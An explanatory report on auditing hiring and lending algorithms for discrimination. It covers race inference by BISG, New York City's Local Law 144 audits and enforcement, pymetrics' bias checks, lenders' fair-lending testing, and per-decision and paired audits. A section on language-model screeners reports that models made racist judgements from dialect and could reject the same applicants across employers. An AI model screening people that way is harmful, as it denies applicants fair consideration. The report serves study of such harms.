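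State and local laws are another reason to check. Husch Blackwell notes that some match or exceed Title VII's protections, and that state and local agencies can enforce them whatever the federal government does. A vendor that sells one hiring model nationwide therefore has to plan for the strictest state in which its customers recruit. But these laws would be vulnerable if the Supreme Court adopted the Justice Department's constitutional argument, because the guarantee of equal protection binds the states as well.

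## Auditing classifiers in hiring and lending

An audit measures how a finished classifier treats different groups. New York City has required audits of some hiring tools since July 2023, and US lenders have tested their models for much longer because bank examiners expect it. An audit's result depends on whose decisions the auditor samples, how the auditor learns each person's group, and which stage and cut-off the figures describe. What the firm must do about a bad result determines how much effect the audit has.

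### Whose decisions, and at which stage

An auditor can sample real applicants, people from a vendor's older records, or invented applicants. Invented applicants allow the tightest comparison, because the auditor can send two applications that differ only in the name. In the largest study of this kind, Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US firms. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kline's team found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. But an outsider who sends invented applications can't tell whether a program or a recruiter rejected them.

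Data on real applicants shows only how a hiring tool treated the people who reached it. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an end-to-end audit of a public employment agency, distinguishes between testing a hiring tool and testing the outcomes of the whole hiring process. It cites earlier research in which women saw fewer online advertisements for high-paying jobs than men did. An audit of the hiring tool would miss that disparity, because women who never saw the advertisements are not among the applicants.

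### Inferring who belongs to which group

An auditor can't compare groups without knowing who is in them. Most lenders don't know their customers' race, except in mortgage lending, where applicants may disclose it. They usually estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with the racial make-up of their neighbourhood. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises large lenders, indicated in a white paper that firms could use this method.

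Errors in the estimates change the measured disparity. Suppose a lender approves 50% of applicants in group A and 30% in group B, so the true impact ratio is 0.6.

| Applicants | Errors in the inferred groups | Measured approval rates | Measured impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 from A, 1,000 from B | 20% of each group labelled as the other | 46%, 34% | 0.74 |
| 9,000 from A, 1,000 from B | 10% of A labelled B, 20% of B labelled A | 50%, 41% | 0.82 |
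| 1,000 from A, 1,000 from B | 200 people from B, of whom 120 were approved, labelled A | 52%, 23% | 0.44 |

In the first two rows, the errors have nothing to do with who got a loan. They mix the groups together, which always makes the gap look smaller:

measured gap = true gap × (a + b − 1)

Here *a* is the share of people labelled A who belong to A, and *b* is the same share for B. The second lender passes the four-fifths rule only because of labelling errors. Its method labels 90% of people in A correctly, but A is so large that the other 10% make up 900 of the 1,700 people labelled B.

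In the third row, the error has the opposite effect and makes the gap look larger than it is. People from B who live in mostly A neighbourhoods are the most likely to be mislabelled, and they may be richer than the rest of B. Counting them in A removes B's most successful applicants. A lender that doesn't know which kind of error it has can't tell whether its figure is too high or too low. It could check the estimates against its mortgage applicants who disclosed their race, although those applicants may differ from its other customers.

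### New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

If the tool selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor reports each group's selection rate and impact ratio. The groups are the two sexes, the racial and ethnic categories in federal employment reports, and each combination of sex with race or ethnicity. If the tool gives scores, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample, then divides each share by the highest group's share.

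The median is easy to calculate, but few employers use it as their cut-off. In the earlier bell-curve example, if the groups are equally large, the median is 57.5. 60% of A and 40% of B score above it, a ratio of 0.67. The same scores gave a ratio of 0.82 at a cut-off of 50 and 0.42 at 70, but an employer using either cut-off could publish the median's ratio of 0.67.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. It also doesn't require audits to cover age or disability, so an audit under this law would not have tested whether iTutor's software rejected applicants above a certain age, as the EEOC alleged. Auditors may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

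*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime.

### What employers have published

Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. If an employer publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is breaking the law or has concluded that the law doesn't apply. *Null Compliance* (2024), which is named for this problem, found only 13 separate audit reports.

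The fullest collection is by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*. They spent hundreds of hours searching for reports published up to early November 2024 and found 44, covering 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one. The city keeps no central list, and some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address.

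At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. This is compatible with the earlier study's finding that 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because that study's 13 reports contained 386 ratios, or about 30 each. If 4% of ratios are low and fall at random, about 70% of reports of that length will contain at least one low ratio.

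Readers can often learn little about an employer from the audit figures it publishes. The law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and a reader usually can't tell how much came from that employer. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses. Auditors may use test data when there is too little real data, and 16% of the reports used it. One auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random-number generator, so the scores would show no real disparity however the tool treated people.

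Auditors also calculated impact ratios inconsistently because they disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1.

Missing information about applicants is the most serious problem, and it affected 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far it could move the results. If *x* applicants have no recorded group, a group's true selection rate must lie between

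selected ÷ (applicants + *x*) and (selected + *x*) ÷ (applicants + *x*)

Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 applicants known to be in group A and 450 of 1,000 known to be in group B, and the auditor doesn't know the group of another 500. The reported ratio of B's selection rate to A's is 0.9. If all 500 applicants of unknown group belonged to B and the tool had rejected them, B's selection rate would be 450 out of 1,500, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6.

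By this calculation, 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case, which is unlikely. When the researchers instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%. Under either assumption, the published figure is less certain than it looks. One auditor reported that tools had "passed" even in audits that lacked group data for the vast majority of applicants.

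### Enforcement in New York

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called that enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. When the comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, most of the calls never reached the department, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

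The department had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found little wrong. The comptroller's office reviewed the same companies and identified 17 potential violations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data, and where employers had posted the results. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to investigate all 17 potential violations or to set up a process for finding offenders without waiting for complaints.

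Both reviews started from employers that had published something, so they provide little information about those that had published nothing. Complaints are unlikely to fill the gap. Consumer Reports' *New Research* found that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits, and applicants who don't know that a program rejected them won't know to complain about it.

Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, but their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits. It produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, including all those with apparently duplicated results.

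### pymetrics before and after deployment

Auditors have had much better access to the hiring-software firm pymetrics. The firm asks applicants to play short online games that measure traits such as attention and willingness to take risks. For each job, it trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random past players. The model then recommends applicants whose play resembles the employees'.

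In summer 2020, a team from Northeastern University audited pymetrics' claim that every model it released satisfied the four-fifths rule. The company funded the audit through a grant to the university, which it had to pay before seeing the findings. The team read the source code, examined seven completed client projects, and confirmed that the code calculated the ratio correctly and did not use race or sex to train the models. The team also fed in fake employee data to try to trick the system, but could not get a biased model past the check.

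One safeguard against releasing an untested model was a checklist of more than 100 questions, which the data scientist had to complete and a colleague had to review. Nothing in the software blocked such a release, so the safeguard depended on people. The auditors thought this was reasonable protection against carelessness or malice.

The auditors could not establish whether pymetrics' models treated real applicants evenly. pymetrics tested each model on past players of its games who had volunteered their race and sex, and the auditors couldn't check how closely those players resembled the people who would apply for a given job. They had also agreed in advance not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule. They didn't examine whether the games predicted good work, so a model could pass the audit without being justified by business necessity.

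Bommasani and colleagues later obtained pymetrics' records of 4.2 million real applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Across all positions combined, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The company had published similar results.

The results changed when the researchers examined each position separately, as the federal guidelines do. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. By that standard, 10.6% of the positions they could test had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and 5.3% on Asian applicants. Black applicants submitted more than a quarter of their applications to such positions.

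An invented example shows how pooling can hide this.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position 1 | 160 of 200 (80%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Position 2 | 320 of 800 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 0.89, with A behind |

Both positions fail the rule, but the pooled figures pass and even make group A look worse off, because most of group B applied to the position with the higher selection rate. New York appears to tell auditors in its official guidance to merge the data this way.

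Some of the failing positions may have had acceptable models, with long-run ratios just above 0.8. The significance test checks whether two selection rates differ, not whether their ratio differs from 0.8. Suppose a model would select 60% of one group and 49% of another in the long run, a ratio of 0.82. With 300 applicants from each group, chance would push the observed ratio below 0.8 about four times in ten. However, only 40% of applicants had given their race, and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 had, so they expect their figures to understate the problem.

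If pymetrics had recommended all applicants to the failing positions at the same rate as the most successful group, about 41,000 more applications from Black and Asian people would have gone forward. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes these as applications from "qualified" candidates, but the study did not measure who was qualified. It also could not determine whether a less discriminatory alternative existed or what employers did with the recommendations. The study establishes only the first of the three steps in a disparate-impact case.

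### Rejection by every employer

The same records show that people were rejected for every position they applied to more often than chance would predict, a harm that an audit of one employer can't detect. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If each position had independently rejected 42% of applicants, the average rate, the figure would have been about 3%. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, compared with almost nobody expected by chance.

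Applicants can take the games only once every 330 days, so different models score the same play. Some employers shared a model. In the study by Kline and colleagues, where firms mostly made separate decisions, the number of applicants rejected everywhere was close to the number expected by chance.

Bommasani and colleagues then had pymetrics rescore a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models. Each of the 939 people with usable results would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models. But people don't apply for every job, and when the researchers limited each person to plausible positions, applicants needed 25 applications to be 99.9% sure of at least one recommendation. They would have needed ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

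Discrimination law may offer no remedy to a person whom every model rejects because of slow reactions in a game. The person might not belong to a protected group, and each employer's impact ratio could be 1.

### Inside the lenders

Lenders seldom publish their tests, so the best evidence of what they do comes from interviews. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen, Koepke and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. Every interviewee who worked at a lender covered by the fair-lending laws described a team responsible for preventing discrimination. Firms not covered by those laws often have no such team.

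A lender usually begins by rating how much harm a model could do, and models that decide who gets a loan receive the closest scrutiny. Staff then review the model's inputs, partly by judgement and partly by measuring how closely each one correlates with a protected attribute. Some lenders sort inputs into red, yellow and green lists. Modellers may not use the red inputs, must justify the yellow ones, and can use the green ones freely because they are clearly connected to creditworthiness.

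For high-risk models, the lender next tests for disparate impact. Many lenders calculate impact ratios or compare the groups' average scores. One lawyer's institution instead compared the model's predictions with each group's past default rate. If the model predicted that 10% of one group and 20% of another would default, and those figures matched past rates, the institution considered the risk low. This method treats accuracy as a justification for the disparity before anyone looks for an alternative. It also carries over any unfairness in the records. If the lender used to charge the second group higher interest, the extra interest may have caused some of those defaults.

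A lender that finds a disparity is supposed to search for a less discriminatory model. A few lenders build thousands of candidates, but most remove one input at a time and retrain. This "drop-one" method works poorly when inputs overlap. If a model uses both postcode and local house prices, which carry nearly the same information, removing either one changes little because the model relies on the other. The lender may then conclude that neither is responsible for the disparity.

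Fear of disparate treatment claims makes the search for less discriminatory models harder. Many lenders don't let their modellers see customers' race, or even the results of the disparity tests. A separate team runs the tests and may tell the modellers to change the model without telling them what is wrong with it. One institution gives its modellers a tool that reports the disparity but limits how often they can use it, because someone who ran it 150 times could work out the information it conceals.

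### Why practice varies, and why examiners matter

Regulators told lenders to test their models but not exactly how, and never said how much performance to give up for a fairer model. Fair-lending staff and modellers therefore argue about this trade-off case by case. Some modellers reject any alternative that performs measurably worse, however slightly. An outside specialist found this inconsistent, because the same firms let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% over time before they retrain it. Business executives make the final decision, and they may keep the original model and accept the legal risk.

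With no rules to follow, some teams tried better methods, while others did as little as they could defend. One lawyer's firm often didn't test conventional credit models because it was confident it could justify them as standard practice. Several interviewees described searches that firms conducted mainly to have paperwork to show a regulator.

Still, interviewees said the work happened more because of regulators than because of lawsuits. The EEOC mostly waits for a worker to complain, while financial regulators can examine a bank whether or not anyone suspects discrimination, and can order it to fix what they find. "We go through fair lending exams all the time," one lawyer said, explaining why the institution worried more about regulators than lawsuits.

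An examiner starts with access to the model, which a rejected borrower seldom has. But firms tested mainly for race and sex, although the law protects other attributes, because regulators seemed content with that. Supervision can also end quickly. The CFPB told its staff to stop pursuing cases or examinations based only on statistics even before it removed disparate impact from its regulation.

The interviews are evidence about motives and procedures, but not about results. The researchers spoke to nobody from small lenders or state regulators. The interviewees' job is to prevent discrimination, so they may describe their work favourably, though this is less of a concern because many of them expressed frustration.

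### Auditing one decision at a time

A group's impact ratio can't tell a rejected applicant whether discrimination affected their own case. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes to test each decision separately. The auditor scores an applicant, changes the protected attributes and their close proxies to the values typical of the favoured group, and scores the applicant again:

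shift = original score − score after the change

If the decision changes too, the program flags it. Suppose the cut-off is 60. A woman who scores 57, and would have scored 62 with the changed values, has a shift of −5, and the program flags the decision. A woman who scores 40, and would have scored 48, has a larger shift, but the program doesn't flag the decision because the employer would have rejected her anyway.

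Barach tried this on the census income data and the COMPAS records, not on hiring data. On the census data, reviewing the 5% of decisions the method ranked highest would find 55% of the people it counts as harmed, compared with 6% if reviewers chose decisions by group membership alone. The test is close to circular, because a person counts as harmed if the change of values would reverse their rejection, and the method ranks people by the effect of the same change. The test shows that the method can direct a reviewer's time, but not that a court would agree about who suffered discrimination.

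The results depend on which inputs the auditor treats as proxies. If the auditor counts education as merit, the method does not correct for it, even where it acts as a proxy for race. Barach found that correcting the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio substantially but not to 0.8, because the merit inputs still correlated with the protected attributes. In US hiring, correcting flagged decisions automatically could also violate the ban on altering test results by race or sex.

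Paired tests are simpler and can detect differences that an impact ratio would miss. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 CVs twice, once with a name common in group A and once with a name common in group B. The program advances 400 CVs under both names, 30 only under the A name and 10 only under the B name. The selection rates are 43% and 41%, so the ratio is 0.95, and an ordinary z test shows no significant difference (z = 0.9). But if the name had no effect, the 40 CVs with different results should split about evenly. A 30–10 split gives a z of 3.2, which is strong evidence that the name affects the outcome. That would support a claim of disparate treatment, and a ratio above 0.8 is not a defence to such a claim.

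### Language models that screen applicants

Paired tests suit language models because a CV is text that an auditor can rewrite. But changing the name may not be enough. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, which found that language models made racist decisions about people based on their dialect. Deleting names from applications would not remove signs of dialect, so an auditor would have to vary the wording as well.

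The benchmark by Li and colleagues suggests that language models can have larger gaps in selection rates than conventional classifiers, but it used census, COMPAS and similar records, not job applications. Results for a language model at one employer also may not apply at another, because each employer writes its own instructions, and asking for "recent graduates" or "a cultural fit" changes how the same model screens applicants. An audit that pooled applicants from two employers would therefore not accurately describe the screening at either one.

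Language models could also make it more common for an applicant to be rejected by every employer. Bommasani and colleagues warn that products from different companies may reject the same people if the products share training data or an underlying model. An applicant might then apply to ten employers and get much the same judgement from each.

### What lawsuits have shown

In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants are suing Workday, rather than the employers that turned them down, alleging that its screening software discriminates by race, age and disability. A court has given preliminary approval for a nationwide group of applicants to pursue the age claim together. The ruling lets others in a similar position join, but it doesn't decide whether the software discriminates. New York's audits would not help these applicants much, because the audits don't report results by age.

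Chien and colleagues listed the case as pending in May 2025 and found the same shortage of tested evidence in other cases. At least six of the 15 legal actions they reviewed had ended in settlements. In one, Meta agreed to develop a non-discriminatory system and to stop using attributes such as race and sex to target housing advertisements. It also paid the maximum legal penalty, $115,054. A settlement can change a firm's conduct, but the court does not rule on which statistics would have proved the case.

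In a typical academic study, researchers know the model, the outcomes and everyone's group, and test which fairness criterion the model meets. An investigator may have none of this information, and has to show that a particular practice caused a disparity and perhaps that a better model was available. Chien and colleagues therefore want more research on missing group information, barriers to information, bias that cascades from one algorithm to the next, and ways to find equally accurate alternatives.

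### Whether audits reduce disparities

Nobody has shown that New York's law narrowed any gap between groups. Gerchick and colleagues identified 25 reports from 2023 but found 2024 counterparts for only 13 of them. Some of the later reports used data from the same period as the earlier ones, and others used new or mixed data. Few indicated whether the tool had changed. A rise in the impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.85 could therefore reflect a better model, different applicants or a different choice of data.

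The evidence from pymetrics is also incomplete. Its internal check blocked models in the auditors' tests, so it probably kept some models with disparities from being used. But some positions still showed an adverse impact among real applicants, and there are no comparable records from before the company adopted the check. In lending, the interviewees said their firms had changed models after testing, but the study did not measure how much the changes narrowed gaps in approvals.

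A vendor could answer the question fairly easily, because software, unlike a recruiter, can rescore the same applicants. The vendor could run the pre-audit and post-audit versions on one set of applicants, apply each employer's cut-off, and compare the selection rates. The rescoring of 939 applicants by 495 pymetrics models shows that this is practical. But it depended on the company's consent, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will make other vendors less willing to give it. They suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the EU already does for large online platforms.
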